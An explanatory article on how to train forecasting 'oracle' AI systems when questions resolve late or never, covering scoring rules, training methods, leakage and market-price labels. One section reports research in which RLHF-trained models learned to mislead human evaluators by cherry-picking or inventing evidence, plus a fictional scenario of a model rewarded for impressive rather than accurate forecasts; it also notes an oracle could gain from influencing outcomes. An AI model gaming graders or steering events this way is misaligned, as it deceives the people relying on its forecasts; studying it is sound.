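# How to reward an oracle AI on questions that resolve late or never

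## What an oracle is trained on, and why late answers are a problem

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, treat this as a form of confinement, because the system cannot move money or operate machines and affects the world only through what people do with its answers. A language model that reads a question about the future and returns a probability comes close to this description. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, survey such systems in finance, weather, health, energy and business operations, though many of them also search the web or run code.

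An oracle is useful only if its answers are accurate, and training can make them accurate only if there is some way to tell good answers from bad ones. The training signal is the number or label used to tell them apart. For a question about the future, the natural signal is the true answer, once it is known. Resolution means both the moment the true answer becomes known and the answer itself. The horizon is the time between the forecast and its resolution. A question about next month's inflation figure has a horizon of a few weeks. If the council of a river city asks whether the water will overtop the flood defences before 2046, the horizon is about nineteen years.

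### Labels and rewards

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and training changes the numerical weights that produce those probabilities. Developers mainly train models with labels or rewards. With labels, they give the model a question and the answer they want, then adjust the weights to make that answer more probable. With rewards (reinforcement learning), they let the model write its own answers, score each one, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more frequent. Labels act only on the forecast, as Xu and colleagues point out, while rewards can also change the steps that lead to it, such as which documents the model looks up.

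Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of training by reward in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events that had already resolved, and gave it only information from before each forecast date. The model answered each question eight times, reasoning separately each time and ending with a probability. A formula scored each probability against the outcome. Training then made responses that scored above the average for that question more likely, and the others less likely.

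Suppose a group has three responses, which give probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%. The event happens, and the penalty is the squared distance from 1, so the penalties are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04. Training pushes the model towards the second and third responses because their penalties are below the average of 0.31. If the event was actually unlikely, this push is in the wrong direction. Over many questions with similar evidence, the pushes balance when the stated probability equals how often such events happen, provided the penalty formula is suitable.

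### Scoring a probability

Some plausible penalty formulas are unsuitable because they encourage a forecaster to misreport its probability. Let p be the probability that the forecaster's evidence supports, q the probability it reports, and y the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose the penalty is the distance between q and y. The teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) observes that the forecaster then does best by reporting 1 whenever p is above one half and 0 whenever it is below. An oracle with good evidence for a 17% chance of flooding would therefore minimise its expected penalty by telling the council that the chance is zero.

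A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its real probability. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, add the word "strictly" for rules under which no other report does equally well. Two strictly proper rules matter most here, and for both of them lower is better:

- The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, (q − y)².
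- The logarithmic score is −log of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened.

Developers who use these scores as rewards flip the sign, because training by reward maximises the reward. The logarithmic score also connects the two ways of training. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) explain in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that minimising it is the same as maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting a statistical model to data. So a developer who trains on labels by making the right answer more probable is usually already using a proper scoring rule.

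The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty takes one line. With probability p the event happens and the penalty is (1 − q)²; with probability 1 − p it does not happen and the penalty is q². The expected penalty is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The term (p − q)² is the loss added by reporting q instead of p, and it is zero only when q = p. The term p(1 − p) remains even if the forecaster is completely honest. This unavoidable loss is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9, and zero only when the outcome is certain. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) gives both terms in this form.

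A Brier score means little without some idea of how uncertain the questions were. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives 0.25 as the score of an unskilled forecaster who always answers 50%, but on many question sets a forecaster can do better by always answering with the base rate. In the 965 test questions of Turtel and colleagues, 28.5% of the events happened, so a forecaster who answered 28.5% every time would have scored about 0.204. The model scored 0.186 before training and 0.165 after training on the Brier score. Compared with the base-rate forecaster, the gain looks respectable but not enormous.

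A single outcome is also a poor guide to who forecasts well. If each year carries an independent 1% chance of overtopping, the chance over nineteen years is about 17%. Suppose one oracle answers 17% and another answers 30%. If no flood comes, the first scores 0.03 and the second 0.09. If a flood comes, they score 0.69 and 0.49, so the worse forecaster gets the better (lower) score about one time in six. Even in 2046, the council would have only weak evidence about the quality of the advice, unless it could pool the result with many others.

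The remainder p(1 − p) depends on the event, not the report, so honest forecasters get better scores on near-certain events than on uncertain ones. This is harmless if the forecaster can't influence p. A forecaster with some influence could lower its expected loss by pushing p toward 0 or 1.

The logarithmic score behaves in broadly the same way, with an unavoidable loss (in natural logarithms) of about 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.33 at p = 0.9. The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. The Brier score can never exceed 1, while the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. Partly for this reason, Turtel and colleagues kept all forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, which caps the penalty at about 6.9. They trained one model on each score, and the two models had nearly equal Brier scores (0.1648 and 0.1653). The model trained on the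 logarithmic score was somewhat better calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies. For most purposes, the choice between the two rules seems to matter much less than the choice of what to score the forecast against.

### Four kinds of hard question

All of this assumes that the outcome y is available. The best-known recent successes of training by reward come from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer at once. *Future-as-Label* (2026), whose method Turtel and colleagues follow, extends the approach to real events by using the later outcome as the check. But Turtel and colleagues' questions have horizons of 7 to 90 days, and the horizon of the council's question is roughly eighty times the longest of these.

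The length matters because training counts reward for an answer or run only within a certain period, called an episode. An episode for a mathematics problem can end within minutes. To reward the flood forecast by its outcome, the developer would have to keep the episode open until 2046. Otherwise, the developer would have to end it early and compute the reward from something else. The council's other questions involve difficulties besides delay.

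- Some questions resolve late. "Will the river overtop the defences before 2046?" has a perfectly definite answer. A flood in 2031 would settle it as a yes that same day, but only the end of 2045 can settle it as a no.
- Some outcomes depend on the answer. If the oracle reports 60% and the council believes it, the city builds a higher wall and the river stays behind it. The forecast may have been right about the river and the old wall, yet the outcome counts against it. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention the reverse case, in which the prediction that a share price will rise leads investors to buy. They propose a counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only on the occasions when nobody reads its answer.
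- Some questions resolve for one option only. "Would raising the wall by one metre or by two serve the city better?" asks for a comparison, and the city will build one wall. In the same way, an oracle's opinion of a medical treatment can receive a score only if somebody actually tries the treatment.
- Some questions never resolve. "Would the money have done more good elsewhere?" has no date on which the answer comes in, and people who agreed on every fact might still disagree about what counts as more good. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss a similar request, to pick the most promising research project from a list. They suggest funding a second project at random for comparison, and accept that the verdict on which did better may be entirely subjective.

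One question can have several of these problems at once, and waiting solves only the lateness. For example, the forecast of overtopping resolves late and also changes its own outcome if the council acts on it.

### Answers that look good to a grader

A developer who wants a training signal this week can ask a person or another model to rate the answer. The rater does not know whether the river will flood, so the rating can reflect only what is visible now, such as the quality of the argument, the sources, and how confident the answer sounds.

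*Recursive forecasting*, Arun's post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes where this could lead. In an invented scenario set in 2032, a model named Requiem gives excellent forecasts at one or two weeks and beats the best human forecasters at one month. In August its user asks about the November election. The answer is more polished than the short-range ones but turns out to be wrong, even about intermediate events that the model should have been able to predict. During training, developers could reward accuracy only on forecasts that resolved within about a month. An automatic grader scored all the longer ones immediately, which rewarded the model for impressive answers rather than accurate ones. Arun calls such a system myopic, meaning that only reward that arrives soon after an answer influences how the system answers. The model could have forecast the election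 reasonably well, but its reward had never depended on doing so.

The scenario is fiction, but experiments support parts of it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using a reward that imitated human preferences. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer. Their approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness barely changed, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence. More time would have helped these evaluators, who had the passage in front of them, but it would not help a grader today check the state of a river in 2045. The models were small and are now old, and the tasks were reading and programming, so applying the results to forecasting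 is an inference.

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small models, over 814 runs, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", often with another language model as the judge. When the judge wrongly rewarded an answer, the error mostly stayed with that one question. Habits about the form of an answer did spread to new questions. In all eight runs that tested this, models whose judges rewarded long answers learned to write longer ones. Doubt about a whole category of questions also spread. One strict judge rejected eleven of twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states, and the model it trained then declined to name 98% of such capitals that it had known before. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model named 94% of the refused capitals correctly.

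That last result resembles the trouble with Requiem, since the model still had the knowledge but the reward had changed whether it used it. Yue and Vance conclude that a grader can shape how a model responds to anything it can detect in the question or in the form of its own answer. A model can detect a distant date in a question, so it seems quite possible for training to make it answer differently when the question says "before 2046" than when it says "by next month", although their questions were about facts and not the future.

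A developer might reply that accuracy learned on short horizons will carry over to long ones. It may. The weakness of a signal that consists only of present ratings is that, if accuracy does not carry over, nothing in the signal will reveal the failure or correct it. Developers therefore look for signals with some firmer connection to the truth, and six are available:

- Real outcomes: score the forecast against what happened, either by waiting or by training on questions that have already resolved.
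- Other people's forecasts: use the probability given by a crowd, a market or a panel of experts as the label.
- Short-term indicators: score against something measurable soon, such as river levels over the next few winters, or against human judgement some years later.
- The oracle's own later forecasts: score each forecast against the next one, and only the last against the outcome (recursive forecasting).
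- Coherence: reward sets of probabilities that obey the laws of probability, so that a flood before 2046 is never less likely than a flood before 2036.
- Agreement with peers: reward an answer by how well it helps to predict the answers of others (peer prediction).

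## Using real outcomes: waiting for them, or training on questions already resolved

A real outcome, such as whether a river overtopped its flood defences, is the most trustworthy training signal because nobody has to judge whether the forecast was persuasive. But outcomes can take too long to arrive. A developer can either store each forecast until its question resolves or train on questions that have already resolved but whose answers the model has never seen.

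### Waiting for the answer

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains models daily by waiting for real outcomes. At 20:00 it gives a model 500 yes-or-no questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84 to 85°F. The model attempts each question four separate times, searching the web and giving a probability, and the system stores the full record of each attempt. At 20:30 the next evening, the system looks up the outcomes, computes the reward (the Brier score with its sign flipped) and updates the model. After eight days of training, three small open models were generally more accurate and better calibrated.

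Even with a one-day wait, Han and colleagues discarded an average of 35.65% of the questions because no answer could be retrieved on schedule. Either the source had not published one or the event had moved. For questions that take years to resolve, discarding whatever is still open would be a serious mistake. Take 1,000 rivers, each with an independent 1% chance of overtopping every year, and ask of each whether it will overtop before 2046. After five years, about 49 of the questions will have resolved, all as yes. A developer who trained on only those questions would teach the model that rivers always flood. To avoid this, the developer has to hold back the known floods until the end of 2045 or ask about each year separately.

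The model that made the forecasts will be obsolete by 2046. Training by reward adjusts the model that wrote a response, and a successor built two decades later would probably never have written the same reasoning. The question, the evidence from 2026 and the outcome will still be useful for training a later model, but they can't help the council that needs advice now. A reward that arrives in 2046 may also give the oracle a stake in what happens before then.

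Delay also slows learning. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) analyses a forecaster that makes a long series of predictions and learns each result some steps later. It measures the forecaster's performance by regret, the total reward of the best fixed strategy in hindsight minus the forecaster's total reward.

Their result depends on how regular the world is. In the adversarial case, outcomes may follow any pattern at all, including the one that is worst for the forecaster. Joulani and colleagues handle this by running several copies of an ordinary learning algorithm. Each copy makes one prediction and then waits for its result before it predicts again, and the system creates a new copy whenever all the existing ones are waiting. With a constant delay of τ steps there are τ + 1 copies. If one copy without delay has regret of at most f(n) after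 n predictions, the whole system has regret of at most

(τ + 1) · f(n / (τ + 1))

For many algorithms f(n) grows roughly like the square root of n, so the delay multiplies the bound on regret by √(τ + 1). Suppose the city asks one question a week, each with a nineteen-year horizon. Then τ is about 990, and the bound is about 31 times larger. Each copy receives one result every nineteen years, so it would need 1,900 years to learn from a hundred results.

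Delay does much less harm in the stochastic case, where outcomes are independent draws from a distribution that never changes. It only adds a term to the regret, roughly proportional to the largest number of results outstanding at any time. The forecaster loses about nineteen years of learning at the start and then improves at the normal pace. The river seems to be between the two cases. Floods are fairly random from year to year, but the climate, building upstream and the condition of the wall all change the odds.

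### How many outcomes it takes

Resolved questions are useful only in large numbers. Suppose events of some kind happen with probability p. One forecaster reports p, and another reports a probability that is wrong by d. The difference between their Brier scores averages d² per question, but it varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 2d√(p(1 − p)). For the average difference to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, the number of independent questions must be

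n = 16 · p(1 − p) / d²

If the true probability is 0.3, it takes about 340 questions to tell a forecaster who says 0.3 from one who says 0.4. Even then, the better forecaster has only about an even chance of leading by the required margin. If the second forecaster says 0.35, it takes about 1,340 questions. Telling apart the council's two oracles, which gave 17% and 30% for the flood, would take forecasts for about 130 independent rivers.

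Independence is hard to achieve, because the same storms fill neighbouring rivers. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, no number of questions can give more information about the average than 1/ρ independent questions would. With a correlation of 0.01, the most you can get is the equivalent of 100 independent questions, which is too few to reliably tell an average of 0.3 from one of 0.4.

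Correlated outcomes can also make gambling look like skill. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster in 2023 that picks one winner of the next American presidential election and makes all its political forecasts fit that guess. It has a 50% chance of an excellent score on the whole set, and a better chance of ranking first than an honest forecaster. A proper scoring rule still favours honesty on average over many possible histories, but the developer trains only on the one that happened. One response to this noise is to train on market prices instead of outcomes.

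### Training on questions that have already resolved

A language model's training text ends at some date, called its knowledge cutoff. The developer can ask the model to forecast events that have happened since then and score the forecasts immediately, because the outcomes are known but weren't in the training text. Testing a forecaster this way is called backtesting.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated forecasting questions from 248,321 news articles dated June 2023 to April 2025. One language model wrote up to three questions from each article, with a resolution date and a short answer taken from the text. A typical question asks who will become prime minister of Ukraine by a given day. A second model rejected questions that the article did not clearly settle, kept the best one from each article, and rewrote those that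 revealed the answer. Before this rewriting, more than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer word for word. Of about 745,000 candidates, 52,183 passed all the filters.

The forecaster also needs evidence from before the question resolved. Chandak and colleagues used an archive of monthly news snapshots instead of live search engines. For each question they retrieved up to five short passages, all published at least a month before the resolution date. Adding these passages improved accuracy by 9% to 18%, depending on the model.

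The questions are open-ended, so the model gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. A version of the Brier score gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². For a guess with a 5% chance, that is only 0.0025, barely more than the zero the model can get by answering "Unknown" with q = 0. The model trained on this reward did that on about 40% of questions. Chandak and colleagues then added one point for a right answer, which raises the expected reward of the same guess to 0.0525. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy improved. The extra point does not depend on q, so reporting q = p still gives the highest expected reward.

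On 302 questions from May to August 2025, their trained 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about fifteen times its size. In *Future-as-Label*, training on outcomes improved a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. Xu and colleagues caution that a system trained on generated news questions has not yet been tested in tournaments against experts.

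In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts on events. For each question, they picked a random forecast date between the opening and the scheduled close, and gave the model news headlines from before that date. They later added 100,000 generated questions. On 1,265 test questions, the average of seven forecasts made after training scored 0.190 (lower is better), compared with 0.215 for the original model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 (then a leading model) and 0.151 for the market price. Training therefore closed about 39% of the gap between the original model and the market.

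In both of these projects the developer chose the evidence. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) instead let the model run its own searches during training, so that the reward could also improve how it looked for information. The model was trained on 2,113 Polymarket questions, with forecasts made 7 to 90 days before resolution. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it learned to search less. On the test questions it scored 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 but slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. The test was hard, because Afifi and colleagues had chosen questions on which the market was undecided and had hidden the market price, but the results still give little evidence of forecasting skill in any of the models.

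Some developers have concluded that outcomes are the wrong thing to reward. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 150 forecasts on 30 live questions and found that those with faulty reasoning picked the right outcome about as often as those without. They generated questions that resolve within three to seven days and added others from prediction markets, but never used the outcomes as a reward. Instead, another language model scored each stage of the research for its searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and record-keeping. The forecaster kept a notebook, its "belief state", and periodically cleared everything else from its working context.

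The resulting model scored 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions, against 0.221 for the original model and 0.134 for the market. Most of that gain came before the graded training began. The notebook alone brought the score to 0.193, and imitation of well-formed examples brought it to 0.162. The remaining improvement of 0.015 could easily be partly due to chance, given only 126 questions. The finding that motivated the method could also mean that the faults the researchers identified do little harm to forecasts. A rubric could score the council's flood forecast today, but that score would be another rating of how the answer looks. Chai and colleagues could tell that their rubric had helped only because their test questions resolved within days or weeks.

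### How GRPO can produce overconfidence

Most of these systems compare the reward for each of several responses to the same question with the group's average, as in the earlier example with three forecasts. The usual method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then divides each response's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which keeps updates at a similar size from question to question. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that this division also distorts forecasts of chance events.

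A small example shows how. Suppose 20% of a certain type of flood wall fail within the period in question, and the model's three responses give probabilities of 10%, 20% and 30%. If the wall holds, the Brier penalties are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09. If it fails, they are 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49. Averaging over both outcomes, with weights of 80% and 20%, gives the push that each response receives:

| Response | Average push without the division | Average push with the division |
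|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.003 | +0.64 |
| 20% | +0.007 | +0.17 |
| 30% | −0.003 | −0.81 |

Dividing by the standard deviation of the penalties makes training favour 10% instead of the honest 20%. When the wall holds, the penalties are close together, so dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the differences between them. When the wall fails, the penalties are about four times as spread out, and the division shrinks the large penalty that should have deterred the overconfident response.

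The distortion compounds as training continues. When a group's forecasts lie close together, training behaves approximately as if the event's odds were its true odds multiplied by the odds the model already reports. This approximation holds for both the Brier and the logarithmic score. Suppose an event has a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. If the model honestly reports 20%, training pushes it towards 1 to 16, or about 6%, and from there towards 1 to 64, or 1.5%. Only events with exactly even odds avoid this effect.

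Bereket and Leskovec saw this pattern in a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own true probability. GRPO drove the forecasts to the lowest available value in every category below 50% and to the highest in every category above it. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.239, against 0.002 when they left out the division. Both versions were on the right side of 50% equally often, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the problem. They then trained a language model to predict whether suppressing a gene would have a strong effect on a cell, and the gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. These experiments used the logarithmic score as the reward. For the Brier score they only calculated the distortion, which was similar.

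In 2025, Turtel and colleagues ran into this problem even with the Brier score as the reward. After standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, but the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence, so they had to add penalties for that. Chandak and colleagues also left the division out. But calibration improved during the eight days that Han and colleagues trained with GRPO, so the drift may take a while to outweigh the benefits of training. Anyone judging an outcome-trained oracle should ask whether its developer kept the division, because an oracle whose forecasts have drifted to the extremes would tell the council that a flood with a 17% chance is practically impossible.

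### When the answer leaks

Training on resolved questions works only if the model does not know the answers. Leaked answers make a forecaster look better than it is in a test. They do more damage in training, because training then rewards the model for finding the leaked answer rather than for forecasting. Chandak and colleagues trained one model on 30,000 of their questions without removing the leaks, and it became a worse forecaster. Training helped once they removed the leaks. Training on 10,000 questions that had passed all the filters helped more than training on 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

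Some leaks come from the model's own memory. Developers publish knowledge cutoffs as a guide for users, and Paleka and colleagues warn against treating them as guarantees. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, but when the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. They concede that it may have guessed, since the press had discussed such a visit in October. Instructing a model to ignore what it learned after a given day does not solve this, because models cannot reliably tell which of their knowledge is that recent, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026). The release date is a safer boundary, and Chandak and colleagues tested only on events after the release of the model they trained.

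Search engines also leak information about later events, even with date limits. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the results to the months before the announcement. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize. Later events can also affect the ranking of correctly dated pages. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had reason to look up at the time.

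Strict filtering can also remove useful evidence. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed material dated after the forecast, and had another model check every remaining result. In one of their published examples, the question was whether Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of June 2026. The filter rejected a Wikipedia article about the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal, and the forecaster relied instead on material from the 2024 election campaign. A model trained with such filtering learns to forecast from worse evidence than it would have in use.

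The leak that matters most for long horizons is that a forecaster can sometimes deduce the answer just from knowing that the question has resolved. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the question had resolved by 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, had a flaw of this type. The flood question has the same flaw, but the implied answer is yes. If someone asked in 2020 whether the river would overtop before 2046, and the question has already resolved in 2026, the river must have overtopped.

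Their remedy is to use only questions for which every possible answer would be known by now. For the council's problem, this leaves only questions that someone asked, or could have asked, in 2007 or earlier. Writing such questions today is risky because news reports favour things that happened. One set of generated questions includes one about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask in advance. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that set correctly.

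### From months to decades

Because long-horizon questions are scarce, outcome training relies on short-horizon ones. Han and colleagues used a horizon of one day, and Afifi and colleagues used horizons of up to 90 days. The developer has to hope that skill at these horizons carries over to questions that take nineteen years to resolve.

No language model has existed long enough for anyone to score it at that distance. ForecastBench, a public benchmark started in 2024, includes horizons of up to ten years, but its ten-year questions cannot resolve before 2034. Chai and colleagues report a ForecastBench score on 229 questions that had resolved by 16 September 2026, about three weeks after they finished training. Chandak and colleagues tested their model on questions about events up to 2028. Its answers became more consistent with one another after training, by 44% on one group of measures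 and 19% on another, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

There is some reason to think that training on resolved questions will also help with longer-term ones. Training Chandak and colleagues' model on forecasting also improved its calibration on general-knowledge and science questions, which suggests that it learned something fairly general about when to be confident. A model that has learned to start from base rates and discount dramatic headlines would presumably forecast better at any horizon.

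But scores on short questions barely reflect some of the errors that matter most over decades. Suppose the yearly chance of overtopping is 1% and an oracle estimates it at 1.5%. On a nineteen-year question, the oracle would report 25% instead of 17%, which might well change the council's decision. On a 90-day question, it would report 0.37% instead of 0.25%, which would worsen its expected Brier score by about 0.0000015. By the formula above, detecting the error would take about 390 independent nineteen-year questions or 25,000 independent 90-day questions.

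These two figures represent similar amounts of observation, between 6,000 and 7,500 years of river. So if the yearly chance never changed, a developer could replace the long questions with many more short ones and lose very little. The case for transfer from short to long horizons depends largely on that condition. With enough 90-day questions from 2025 and 2026, a developer could estimate the chance of a flood in those years. But a large part of what the council is asking is how warming, new housing upstream or neglected maintenance will have changed that chance by 2040. However many short questions the developer used, they would reveal very little about that, or about whether the oracle can reason well about such slow changes.

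A more direct test would use a model trained only on old texts. For example, a developer could train one on text written before 2007, ask it about the years up to 2026, and check its nineteen-year forecasts immediately. The developer could also test whether practice on short questions improves the model's long forecasts. With less text to learn from, the model would probably forecast worse than current ones. Keeping out later knowledge would also take a lot of work, since archives contain misdated pages and pages that were edited later. The news archive that Chandak and colleagues used dates only from 2016, which limits it to horizons of about ten years.

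Even in a perfectly clean collection, the outcomes would be correlated. The same financial crisis and pandemic influenced the answer to every nineteen-year question asked in 2007, so thousands of these questions might provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent ones. A series of such models, with cutoffs going back to 1931, would cover only five separate nineteen-year periods.

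## Crowd, market and expert forecasts as labels

A developer who cannot wait until 2046 for a question to resolve can use someone else's forecast as the label now. The forecast can be the price on a prediction market or the median probability from a panel of hydrologists, and the developer trains the oracle to report the same number. A typical market contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents corresponds roughly to a probability of 30%. A forecast used this way is called a proxy label. It is available however far away the resolution date is, and it cannot leak the outcome because nobody knows the outcome yet.

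### What a model learns from a price

The formula for the expected Brier score extends to any label. Let m be the label, q the model's report, and x everything the model sees about the question. The expected squared difference between q and m is

E[(q − m)² | x] = Var(m | x) + (q − E[m | x])²

As before, the report q affects only the second term, which is now zero when q equals E[m | x], the average label across all questions that look the same to the model. The logarithmic score has its minimum at the same point. A model trained on prices therefore learns the average price, which equals the honest probability only if the crowd's errors average to zero across those questions.

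Prices are attractive as labels because they are much less noisy than outcomes. Suppose the true probability is 0.3. An outcome label then has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, while a crowd forecast with a typical error of 0.1 has a squared error of only 0.01. But training averages over many similar questions, which reduces independent noise but not a bias that the crowd has on all of them. The table gives the expected squared error of the average label. In the last column, the crowd's error includes a shared bias of 0.05, and the rest is independent across questions.

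| Similar questions | Outcome labels | Crowd labels, no shared bias | Crowd labels, shared bias of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.001 | 0.0033 |
| 100 | 0.0021 | 0.0001 | 0.0026 |
| 1,000 | 0.00021 | 0.00001 | 0.0025 |

With the shared bias, outcomes become the better labels after about 80 questions. This number falls to 21 if the whole error of 0.1 is shared, and if none of it is shared, outcomes never become the better labels. A developer who has only the crowd's forecasts can't tell which case applies.

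### Coin flips and Polymarket prices

Amit Levy compared the two kinds of label in an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*. He started with arithmetic, where he could control the noise. He took school word problems with answers between 25 and 75 and used them to train a small open model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, in three ways. The first version earned more reward for answers closer to the correct one. For the second, Levy treated the correct answer as a percentage chance and drew the label at random, so an answer of 30 became 100 with a 30% chance and 0 otherwise. The third earned reward only for correct formatting.

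After 512 examples, the exact-answer version was right about 75% of the time and the format-only version, which had no signal, about 67.5%. The coin-flip version averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points between runs. Levy concludes that the noisy signal was usually worse than none, but the coin-flip version scored only one standard deviation below the format-only version, which is weak evidence of harm. It scored four standard deviations below the exact-answer version, which is a large gap. Because the exact answers contained no errors, this part of the thesis shows the value of crowd forecasts that are perfectly accurate.

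Levy then used GRPO to train three sizes of Qwen on the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume. Another model searched the web and wrote a short news summary for each question. The label was the current market price. The reward was negative cross-entropy, which is the logarithmic score averaged over the two outcomes and weighted by the market's probabilities. Levy capped the loss on any question at 5.

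| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | −1.661 | −0.415 |
| Qwen 3B | −0.975 | −0.305 |
| Qwen 7B | −0.995 | −0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (not trained by Levy) | −0.62 | |

All three small models ended up closer to the market than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that was already old by then, but Claude was a weak baseline. Always answering 50% scores −0.69 whatever the prices are. Claude did only slightly better than that, and the untrained Qwen models did far worse. Even copying the market exactly scores below zero, for example −0.33 when the price is 10%. If the average price were 12%, a model that answered 12% to every question would score about −0.37. The trained models may therefore have learned little more than that most Polymarket contracts are long shots, and the comparison with Claude doesn't rule this out.

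The results also varied a good deal. Levy ran each size twice and gives a standard deviation of 0.275 for the trained 7B model. If that describes the two runs, one scored about −0.21 and the other about −0.60, hardly better than Claude. Those scores would be hard to reconcile with his statement that the runs levelled off between −0.48 and −0.3. Larger models did no better after training, which Levy attributes to the short summaries. In one example, the summary wrongly implied that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had broken down in time for the market to resolve as yes. The trained model answered 100%, while the market stood at 0.6%. When Levy provided longer summaries, Claude improved more than the trained models.

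All of these scores measure how close a forecast is to the market price rather than to what happened. If the price is 10% and the event then happens, a forecaster who knew it would happen and answered 99.9% would still receive the worst possible score, −5. The market price always gets the best possible score, so no model can show that it forecasts better than the market. The scores are still informative to the extent that market prices are accurate. In a 2025 experiment by Turtel and colleagues, Polymarket prices had clearly better Brier scores than the trained model.

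Levy had first tried to train on outcomes. He used resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus, two forecasting platforms, and let models of up to 14 billion parameters read Wikipedia articles as they stood before each forecast date. The models consistently ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy blamed noise in the outcomes, but in a note added to the thesis in October 2026 he regrets keeping GRPO's division by the standard deviation and says that this weakens his outcome-based results. The coin-flip runs also kept the division. It usually pushes forecasts towards 0 or 1, so it probably doesn't explain why the models settled on 50%, but it did put the outcome labels at a disadvantage. The outcome runs also used different questions and different evidence from the Polymarket runs. Since Turtel and colleagues and Chandak and colleagues trained on outcomes without such a collapse,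 the thesis is stronger evidence that price labels are quick and easy to obtain than that they are better than outcome labels.

### Mixing prices with outcomes

A developer can use different labels for different kinds of event. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) recommend using market prices as labels for kinds that are rare in the training data and outcomes for kinds that are common, which fits the table above. They also consider a third label, the market price at some date between the forecast and the resolution.

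A later price reflects some of what has happened since the forecast, so it is a noisier label than the early price but a less noisy one than the outcome. Suppose an event has a 30% chance today, and a test next month is equally likely to move that to 50% or 10%. As a label for today's forecast, next month's price, if accurate, has a variance of 0.04, compared with 0.21 for the outcome. For the flood question, the developer could use experts' estimates from 2030, after four more winters. This label can also correct the crowd's initial mistakes, but not those it is still making in 2030. Lee and colleagues point out that where no market exists, the model's own later forecast could be the label.

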